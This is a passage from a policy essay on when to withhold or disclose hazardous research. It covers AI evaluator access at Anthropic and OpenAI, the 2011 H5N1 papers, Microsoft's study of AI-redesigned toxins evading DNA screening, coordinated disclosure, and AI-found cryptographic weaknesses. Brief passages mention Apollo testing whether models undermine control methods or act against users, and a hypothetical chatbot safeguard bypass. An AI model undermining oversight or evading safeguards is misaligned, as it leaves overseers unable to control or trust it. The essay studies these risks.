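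| What evaluators can say about the limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators with deep access would share evidence and conclusions. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can redact material such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

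These terms are much narrower than the right to redact "any non-public information" that applied to the November study. How much more METR can publish will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories, since much of the evidence about faster research could count as information about model architectures. METR's right to call a redaction unjustified gives Anthropic some reason not to interpret the categories too broadly. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

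The four groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A delay can give OpenAI time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, provided the delay has a firm end date.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access in September. AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he praised the choice of evaluators and was glad that OpenAI was running the programme at all. Limited access restricts what evaluators can publish and leaves the company with less to redact, because they can't report evidence they haven't seen.

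The evaluators can at least describe such limits. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce sets out what it will study in its six-week pilot, what it expects to publish and the conditions its staff will work under. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls the right to explain its conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods meant to control them.

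By early December, Apollo was saying publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo said this might leave it unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behavior. If Apollo later reports no clear evidence of a problem, readers will know that limited access may be the reason.

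### Logged reasons and release dates

All these arrangements depend on an evaluator the company has agreed to admit. Navaie's disclosure ladder, proposed in July 2026, would instead build some of the checks into the research record. A group that held material back would log its reasons, and a time lock would set when the material becomes available. Commercial secrecy is one of the accepted reasons, so a company would not have to present a trade secret as a danger to the public.

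Suppose DeepMind had logged its reason for holding back the paper on ChatGPT as "security flaws that OpenAI has not yet fixed" and planned to release it on 1 October. If OpenAI fixed the flaws in August and the paper still hadn't come out in November, the stated reason would no longer explain the delay. To prevent anyone from changing the entry later, the company could give a sealed copy to an outside body on the day of the decision.

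Release dates would also help separate commercial motives from safety motives, because commercial secrets often lose their value faster than dangerous information stops being dangerous. In the earlier example, a company withheld five dangerous papers and 20 harmless ones. If commercial holds expired after six months and only a demonstrated hazard could justify an extension, the 20 harmless papers would be published and the five dangerous ones would stay withheld. But this works only if somebody independent can read the papers before granting an extension, because otherwise the company could relabel a commercial secret as a hazard.

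There is little evidence yet on how well the scheme would work. In a trial of the wider code that includes the ladder, raters scored eight alignment papers and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that people can apply the scoring rules consistently to published papers, but it doesn't show whether a company would log its reasons honestly when a valuable secret was at stake.

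Navaie also recognises that a group may be at a disadvantage if it is the only one to adopt the code. A company that logged its reasons would give critics material that more secretive rivals could withhold. Navaie therefore designed the scoring rules for research venues and funders as well as laboratories. A conference could refuse papers that leave out code or data without a logged reason, which would hold every company that submits papers to the same rule. But the rule would not cover papers that a company never submits, such as "strategic" papers under an embargo.

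## Bird flu and AI-designed proteins: outside review of two life-science papers

Biologists have let outsiders judge dangerous papers for longer than AI researchers have. In 2011 a US government advisory board advised against publishing two bird flu studies in full, then reversed its advice in 2012. In 2025 the journal *Science* published a Microsoft-led study of AI-designed proteins without some of its data and code, and an outside nonprofit now decides who can see the withheld material.

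### The board's first recommendation

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed many of those it infects. In 2011 two teams reported laboratory-modified versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*.

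The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work. That autumn, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, reviewed both papers. The board can't block a paper. Its advice goes to the director of NIH and the health secretary, whose department then consults the rest of the government (NSABB, 2012).

In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish both papers without the details that could help someone misuse them. Selected scientists would get the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The board wanted to warn the public that H5N1 could become able to spread among mammals. Until then, scientists hadn't known whether it could.

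The World Health Organization (WHO) then held a two-day meeting on the papers, which ended on 17 February 2012. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that the 22 experts who attended included Fouchier, Kawaoka, people from the US institute that had funded them, and a member of the board. Infection Control Today also lists among the participants bioethicists, journals that wanted to publish the research, and countries that had supplied the viruses.

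The experts agreed that publishing the full papers later would do more for public health than publishing parts quickly, according to UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012). They also extended a voluntary pause in research on new laboratory-modified H5N1 viruses to allow time to address public concerns and review laboratory safety. They knew the subject well, but several stood to gain from publication.

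### Why the board reversed itself

The US health department called the board back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012. Its 18 voting members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause a significant and near-term risk to public health and safety, or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. This default put the burden of proof on those who wanted to withhold a paper.

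The majority and the minority used similar language about Fouchier's paper but reached opposite conclusions:

| Question | 12 members | 6 members |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the paper soon? | No, because the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because they appeared to be both |
| Would it help public health? | It might improve monitoring of the virus and decisions about vaccines | It might, but probably not soon, and it could distract from more important changes in wild viruses |

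The majority also worried that if the United States appeared to be hiding information that could protect people elsewhere, other countries might become less willing to share their own. The six dissenters agreed that international cooperation mattered, but didn't think it justified publishing this paper.

Since December, Fouchier and Kawaoka had clarified their results and rewritten their papers, so the board was no longer judging quite the same ones. The board had also seen unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild and received a classified security briefing. Kawaoka believed that a better understanding of the work's value for public health had influenced the decision, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. With so many changes at once, outsiders can't tell which of them mattered most.

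One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, also complained about the process. In a letter to NIH that April, he wrote that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that would produce the result they got. The board reported hearing from security experts as well as flu researchers, journal editors and the two papers' authors. This counts somewhat against the complaint, but a list of professions doesn't show what each person argued or how long they spoke, and the public couldn't check because the meeting was closed. Assigning one person to argue for withholding would have made the complaint easier to answer.

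The health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board could reverse itself only because it had first recommended withholding the details. This is a good argument for a temporary hold when the evidence is changing quickly. But nobody had said in December what new evidence would prompt another review, or when the board would meet again. The second review took place because new information came out of the WHO meeting and the health department chose to act on it.

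One weakness of the test is that it mainly covers near-term risk, even though a published paper stays available. If only a few experts can use a method today and thousands can in ten years, most of the harm may come after the period the board considered. The clause about risks that no benefit could justify may cover the worst of these cases, but not more moderate ones.

### US rules since 2012

The board thought a finished manuscript was a poor place to start a review. By then the researchers have done the experiment, several people know the results, and the journals are waiting. The board wanted officials to identify dangerous research early and keep monitoring it.

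On 29 March 2012, the day the board met, the US government released a policy along these lines for *dual-use research of concern*, meaning life-science research that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. In 2014 it added a policy on the duties of research institutions, and in 2017 it issued guidance on potential pandemic pathogens. In 2024 it combined these rules in a single policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

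The day before, on 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on dangerous biological research. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. It also suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The science office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

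The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society and that has, or is substantially likely to have, one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. The ban would probably cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

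Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy. If a project might be covered, they and a committee at their institution assess its risks and benefits, and a single independent review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The body must name its members, confirm they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say the policy doesn't apply. After a violation, an institution can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

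The policy covers publication in much less detail. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. A funded project may have a plan for handling sensitive information, and researchers who unexpectedly produce something in the banned category must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether they can publish what they have already found, so a surprising result could raise the same publication question as in 2011, with no body clearly responsible for answering it.

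Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance. NIH said in a July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that it would keep the affected projects on hold until its own requirements were in place. By then the suspension, which was supposed to give officials four months to write new rules, had lasted more than a year. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years, but that does little for researchers whose projects are on hold now.

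The policy prohibits purely computational research only if it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list. A study like Microsoft's, which redesigned proteins on a computer, would mostly fall outside the ban, so its authors and the journal would still have to decide what to publish.

### Microsoft's protein study

Companies that make custom DNA use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign known toxic proteins so that this software often missed them. They worked entirely on computers.

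They told a few trusted contacts, including some in the US government, and then followed a practice from computer security, in which the finder of a flaw gives defenders time to fix it before telling the public. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then tested whether the fixes also worked for other dangerous proteins, eventually using a set of 72.

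In July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries, about the flaw and the fixes. The team worked confidentially with partners for ten months, according to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*. The secrecy was meant to help defenders and became less useful to them once most companies had installed the fixes, so there was a natural point to end it. The fixes were incomplete, and the team expects to need new ones as design tools improve.

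Deciding what to publish took far longer than the two-week first fix. Wittmann said the team wrote a paper within a month and expanded it within two, but then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what it should contain.

The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could check the work and build on it, while others thought the details would help attackers. In December 2024 the team posted a preliminary version, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, which left out much of the information in the final paper.

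Reviewers at *Science* asked for some of the sensitive details that Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues had withheld from *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The team responded by letting an outside organisation permanently control access to the sensitive material. *Science* accepted this arrangement and published the paper on 2 October 2025. Horvitz believes it was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

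### How IBBIS controls access

The custodian is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from biology. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and a co-author of the paper, said on the podcast that the team chose what to withhold by asking what harm somebody might do with each piece of material, and whether publishing it would change the risk at all. This is a test of marginal risk, and she said it let them publish more than they otherwise would have.

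They sorted the remaining material into three tiers. The lowest contains the redesigned protein sequences, the next adds a record of whether the screening software caught each one, and the highest contains the code. The authors thought each tier could save an attacker some work, though Alexanian was careful not to claim that any of them would "open the floodgates".

Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement, including a promise of confidentiality, before they receive the material. The committee presumes that most researchers with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should get access. Applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one. The default is therefore to withhold the material from the general public and share it with people who pass a basic check.

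IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they think it has made a mistake. This is more than many reviewers offer, but it isn't an independent appeal, because the reply goes back to IBBIS.

IBBIS is also not fully independent, because Alexanian helped write the paper and Microsoft provided the endowment that pays for the programme. Neither has an obvious reason to turn down qualified scientists, so this may matter little. But if an applicant wanted to show that the paper was wrong, a committee with no connection to the authors would be more credible.

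The withheld screening results could also embarrass companies whose software performed badly, and one author, James Diggans, works for a DNA company whose screening had missed the redesigned proteins. The safety reason for withholding them is convincing by itself, and the paper reports that some tools did poorly. Still, it would help if someone without a stake in the industry confirmed that each result belonged in a restricted tier.

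The programme has rules for *declassification*, moving material to a less restricted tier or making it public, once the risks subside. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give a date for reviewing the tiers or explain how anyone would measure the risk. Diggans suggested repeating the whole study every six months, because the AI tools it used were already two years old. He wanted to know whether the defences were keeping up, but repeating the study could also show whether the withheld material still gave an attacker any advantage. For example, if newer public tools could easily produce everything in the lowest tier, IBBIS could release it.

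### A board and a custodian

The flu board made one recommendation about each paper, covering all readers, whereas IBBIS decides separately on each applicant. If IBBIS approves the wrong person, only that person gets the material unless it leaks, and IBBIS can tighten its checks for later applicants. The board had no such chance to learn from a mistaken release.

But each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak, as in Conjecture's arithmetic. If each of 100 approved users has a 99% chance of keeping the material secure, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. A custodian that approves applicants generously, as IBBIS intends to, should therefore expect some material to leak eventually. Managed access delays misuse and makes it less convenient, which may be enough for material that saves an attacker only some work. It would be a poor way to protect material that could cause a catastrophe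 if a single copy leaked.

A custodian is also badly placed to decide whether anyone should have the material at all. In the protein study, the authors set the tiers after consulting others, and IBBIS applies them. The flu board, which included members from outside the research teams, considered whether the benefits justified publication. In a good system, a board could set the tiers and reconsider them on fixed dates, while a custodian handles applicants in between.

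The flu board wanted a system like this. Its original plan depended on giving the full papers to selected scientists, but in March 2012 it reported that there was still a "pressing need" for a workable way to do this, and that many of the obstacles were legal. It asked the government to build a system quickly because it expected researchers to soon produce results too dangerous to publish widely. The lack of such a system may have made full publication more attractive, since a redacted paper would have kept the details from health officials as well as attackers.

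Managed access has become more common in biology since then, but the arrangements differ. Biohub, which offers AI models for biology, vets its own users, and its reviews for restricted searches and sequences may take up to 30 days, according to its *Request for Research Access*. A developer knows its own tools best, but it gains from having more users and may prefer some applicants to others. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access and criteria for who counts as a legitimate user. If several custodians adopted the same criteria, it would be easier to notice when one treated applicants unfairly.

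### When reviewers have no stated test

The flu board's stated test showed that its members disagreed mainly about what the modified viruses could do, a question that further evidence could in principle settle. Without a test, one member might have voted based on the danger, another on scientific freedom and a third on diplomacy, and nobody would have known what evidence could change the result.

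The protein team had no accepted test for deciding what to publish. Alexanian said there was no consensus on how to handle information hazards in biotechnology, and that some people thought researchers should never share such information while others thought nobody could build defences without it. Experts this divided will give conflicting advice about almost any paper. The team made progress by narrowing the question to how much each piece of data would add to what an attacker could already do. Wittmann hopes other teams can follow this example and avoid most of the delay.

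AI developers have a similar problem with training data. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the researcher Pannu says that no expert-backed guidance exists on which biological data poses meaningful risks, so some developers guess and voluntarily leave out data on viruses. Careful developers may therefore exclude data that is harmless, while careless ones can include dangerous data without breaking any rule.

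A vague test can cause much the same trouble as having no test. The 2026 US policy covers research that experts would expect to have a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes research where such an outcome is possible but highly unlikely. One reviewer could take "non-trivial" to mean 1% and another 20%. Under the policy, reviewers should also weigh the possible medical benefits against the possible harm, but it doesn't specify how much benefit would be enough.

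Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The same article says that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the work involves antibodies and has no direct connection to a pathogen. If that description is right, officials have stopped much research that the order probably wasn't aimed at.

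Researchers may also avoid a subject if they can't predict what reviewers will allow. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broadly defined research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. A precise test has drawbacks too, because people can design work to fall just outside it and the people who write it can't foresee every danger. The US government chose a broad definition over its earlier list of named pathogens partly to avoid these problems. It could keep the broad definition and publish worked examples of research that passes and research that fails, which would be more informative than adding another adjective to the definition.

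### Who pays for permanent custody

A board can stop work once it has given its advice, but a custodian has to keep paying for secure storage and for people to review applications. If the money runs out, the custodian may have to delete the material, end all access to it or hand it to somebody less careful.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment so that the investment returns can fund the programme indefinitely. Horvitz modelled this on Stanford's century-long study of AI, which has its own endowment. Under a succession plan, another trusted organisation would take over the programme if IBBIS closed.

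Permanent custody is expensive even when the yearly bill is small. Suppose vetting and storage cost $100,000 a year and an endowment earns 4% after inflation. Funding this forever takes $2.5 million up front, while funding it for ten years takes about $810,000. Setting a firm date to release the material after ten years, if the risk allows it, would save about two-thirds. But once someone has paid for permanent custody, the custodian has no financial reason to release anything, and may have a reason not to if its staff depend on the programme.

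Few university laboratories could afford such an endowment for a single paper. If custody depends on the authors' money, wealthy companies can publish sensitive work with managed access, while other researchers must choose between publishing everything and leaving the evidence out. Charging applicants would shift the cost to users, but it would exclude poorer researchers, including some in countries where a disease is most common. A shared archive funded by governments or research funders would be fairer and probably cheaper per paper. It would also resemble what the flu board asked the US government to build in 2012.

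## Security flaws: a presumption of disclosure with a delay

Microsoft's protein team followed *coordinated disclosure*, a practice computer security researchers use for ordinary software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the program's maker privately and sets a deadline. The maker writes a *patch*, a change that removes the flaw, and the researcher then publishes the details.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If a patch comes out in time, the team waits another 30 days so that people can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. A maker that has nearly finished its patch can ask for up to two more weeks. Otherwise, the team publishes the flaw at the deadline even if it hasn't been fixed.

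### What the deadline does

Under coordinated disclosure, a flaw becomes public at the deadline even if nobody acts, whereas MIRI's results stayed secret unless someone acted to release them. A maker that wants more time has to justify it. Everyone knows from the first day when the secrecy will end, so no separate reassessment is needed.

Security researchers adopted deadlines because makers often ignored private reports. A company that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has little reason to pay for a patch. A long delay is also risky because somebody else may find the flaw. If the chance of that is 10% a year, it is about 2.6% over 90 days but 41% over five years. If the second finder is a criminal, users won't know they need protection.

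A fixed deadline suits some makers better than others. The owner of a website may fix a flaw in an afternoon, while a maker of hospital equipment may have to test a patch for months. Publishing the flaw on day 90 could then help someone attack a hospital that had no way to protect itself. An extension would prevent this, but makers who expect extensions have less reason to hurry.

### How the US government handles its own finds

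A government that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it, because its spies can use it to break into other countries' computers. But the same flaw exposes its own banks and hospitals. US agencies settle this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an internal review whose charter the White House published in November 2017. Under the charter, the government discloses a flaw unless it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. A case goes through these steps:

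1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement among themselves, the Equities Review Board decides. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA. The board looks for consensus and otherwise votes by majority.
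4. An agency that disputes the result can take the case to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reviews it again every year.

The criteria cover defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commercial interests, and relations with other countries. Board members consider how many people use the product, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw, whether users would install a patch, and whether an agency could get the same intelligence some other way. They can also choose a middle course, such as telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

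On paper, this procedure is more complete than the one OpenAI had for GPT-2 or the one Conjecture has for its secrets. It has a stated default, written criteria, members who want different things, a route for appeal and a yearly review. The main doubt is whether the default is followed in practice.

In 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also helps to protect US ones, said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Critics replied that the NSA hadn't said how long it used the flaws before disclosing them. The percentage also counts every flaw equally, so an agency could disclose 91 minor flaws, keep the nine most powerful and report the same number.

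The first public figures under the charter were for 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws. Ten of these had come before the board in earlier years, which suggests that repeated review leads the government to disclose some flaws it first kept secret. But the government didn't publish how many flaws it withheld, so outsiders can't tell how often it overrides the presumption of disclosure.

Critics also object to the exceptions. A contract with the seller can prevent an agency from submitting a flaw for review. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid for a way into a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw because it hadn't bought the technical details. The NSA, one of the agencies that gain most from secrecy, also runs the process's secretariat. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the process was built to weigh secrecy against safety,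 but that the scales "are tilted".

Wrongly keeping a flaw secret can do great harm. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft after hackers had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, attackers used the stolen tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that hadn't installed the patch. A yearly review would have given officials several chances to disclose the flaw before the theft, though they might have decided to keep it secret each time.

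### When publication helps defenders

AI researchers have borrowed many of their arguments from computer security. For example, one of the students who copied GPT-2 criticised OpenAI's delay of several months by pointing out that software flaws often stay secret for only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe think such arguments need more care, because publication helps defenders only under certain conditions.

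Besides asking whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, they ask whether attackers could understand and apply it. They then ask the same questions about defenders, and add three more:

- How many extra people would work on a defence after publication?
- Does an effective defence exist?
- How expensive would it be to get the defence to everyone who needs it?

Software flaws do well on these tests. Makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Nuclear engineering does badly because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help its neighbour defend itself against a nuclear weapon.

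Shevlane and Dafoe expect much AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because it exploits how people deal with each other. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. They succeeded because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no company can remove with a software update.

Using AI to detect AI-generated content is a common proposal, but it has drawbacks. A program that listens for fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their attacks. In experiments with Grover, a model built to write fake news, the articles left after removing those its detector recognised were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. This is a reason not to make a detector freely available, even though it is a defensive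 tool.

Defenders may also learn little from publication that they couldn't work out themselves. A company like Facebook, which would have to deal with fake posts, employs many AI researchers who may make the same discovery first. Smaller defenders have no such staff, so they may gain more from publication if they can use what they read.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases". They compared examples rather than counting cases. They also left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so publishing could still be worthwhile in those cases.

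Their questions also help distinguish kinds of AI research. Suppose a researcher finds a trick that makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards. If the chatbot runs on its developer's servers, the developer can fix it for everyone at once, and a 90-day deadline would work well. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't update their copies. The trick is then more like the flaw in master keys, whose discoverer saw no complete remedy except replacing the master-key system.

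### The objection to an open-ended delay

In February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to OpenAI calling its treatment of GPT-2 "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means that knowledge of a flaw becomes public within a reasonable time, but OpenAI was withholding its model with "no date or plan for final release".

EFF's objection applies even if OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2 as dangerous. OpenAI had copied only the first half of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder stays silent. The second half ends that silence, which stops the finder or the maker from abusing it.

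EF​F also pointed out that OpenAI had no maker to warn, because the weakness was in society, so the public had to know about it. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that weaknesses in society can't easily be fixed, but they conclude nearly the opposite, that publication then does less good. Which view is right depends on what people can do once they know. A warning about cloned voices helps because a family can agree on a password. But the family doesn't need the voice-cloning software, and a researcher can often publish the warning without it.

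A delay can stop less capable people from misusing a tool, and it can give defenders time if they know enough to prepare. EFF's last argument therefore goes too far in claiming that no period of silence would reduce the risk, because powerful institutions would reproduce the work. But the argument is a good reason to ask how anyone will use the delay.

### Who knew about the December weaknesses

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 pose a harder version of this problem. The companies told the US government first, and officials then told the public.

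On 2 December the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the faster move, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

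A day later NIST (2026), which sets US civilian standards for cryptography, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster, but it didn't name any weak algorithm. Soghoian points out that NIST referred only to research "reported by Anthropic", which seems to mean the separate lattice results that the company had already published. If so, NIST hadn't publicly addressed the secret findings, even though it is responsible for the affected standards.

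Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid, and that his agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it, and said people generally "should not worry about their bank account security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He referred questions about who had found it and why the details were secret to the NSA.

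The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* followed on 5 December. In it, the companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They said they would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

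The companies gave no date or condition for naming the algorithms or publishing the methods. The NSA said they had worked with the government to "responsibly disclose" the discoveries. By EFF's definition, they had so far done only the first half of responsible disclosure.

### Why 90 days would be too short

Cryptography is a better case for disclosure than fake voices, because a good defence already exists. But it spreads far more slowly than a software patch:

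| | Ordinary software flaw | Imitated voices | December weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defence? | Yes, a patch | Only partial ones, such as detectors and passwords | Yes, the post-quantum standards |
| How quickly can it spread? | Often within weeks | Slowly, because people have to change their habits | Over years |
| Does it remove the problem? | Yes, once installed | No | For new messages, but not for recorded ones |
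| Could attackers find the method themselves? | Often | Some could | Two companies did so separately |

An executive order in June set the US timetable, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. Organisations must protect their most important systems by 2030, or 2031 for *digital signatures*, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Agencies have until 2035 to finish. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030.

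A 90-day deadline starting on 2 December 2026 would end on 2 March 2027. Publishing the method then could expose systems whose owners had done nothing wrong, since even Anthropic and OpenAI may not have finished moving by that date. Outsiders also can't tell when the 90 days should have started, because the companies have kept the exact discovery dates secret.

Waiting until everyone has moved is also risky, because another group may find the weaknesses first. Suppose the chance of that is 20% a year. Over four years, roughly the time until Britain's deadline, it would be about 59%. The true rate could be much higher, because AI models are improving quickly and two companies have already succeeded. The companies noted that American laboratories "are not the only research labs".

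Moving to new cryptography also protects only future messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If the weaknesses affect encryption, publishing the method in 2031 could still expose a medical record intercepted in 2026. By contrast, a method for forging an old type of signature is of little use once computers no longer accept that type. Publishing the same mathematical result could therefore become safe for signatures earlier than for encryption.

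This makes conditions more useful than a single deadline. The companies could promise to name the algorithms once major browsers and banks have protected themselves, and to reconsider publishing the method once most systems reject the old signatures. They could also promise an immediate review if someone else finds the weaknesses, since secrecy would then protect much less. A yearly review like the one in the 2017 charter would catch changes nobody foresaw.

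### Whether to name the weak algorithms

The companies withheld both the method and the names of the weak algorithms. An attacker needs the method, but the names would help a company with thousands of old systems decide which to replace first. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, so the names would matter most to organisations responsible for the rest.

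Naming an algorithm would help attackers too, because they would know where to look. Conjecture and EleutherAI both thought the most dangerous part of a discovery can be the news that something works. But the agencies and companies had already announced that some cryptography in use was weaker than people had thought, and within days experts started narrowing down which algorithm it might be.

The NSA's guidance told operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods that the government hadn't approved, some of which secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from this list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit *elliptic curves*, a common type of cryptography. He also inferred that the attack might not need a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, said a reliable source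 had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Soghoian collected these reports and warned that they might be wrong. The guidance doesn't describe any of the listed methods as broken.

If the guesses are right, withholding the name did little to slow a skilled attacker, but if they are wrong, some organisations may replace the wrong systems first. Soghoian mainly worries that people who don't know what is weak will panic and rush an upgrade that needs years of planning, causing important services to fail. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advice and that it describes a long-term priority rather than an emergency.

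The argument against naming the algorithms is that defenders already know they should move to the post-quantum standards, whichever old algorithm is weak. This is convincing for a company that can move everything at once, but less so for a hospital that can afford to replace only a tenth of its systems this year and must choose which ones.

### Outside review of the findings

Anthropic handled its lattice results differently, giving several outside cryptographers two weeks to examine them before publication. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the cryptographers agreed that the new attack was mathematically important but estimated that using it on the current standards would take far more than 2^1000 steps on a quantum computer, which is completely impractical. Readers could therefore compare the company's account with an independent one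 on the day of release.

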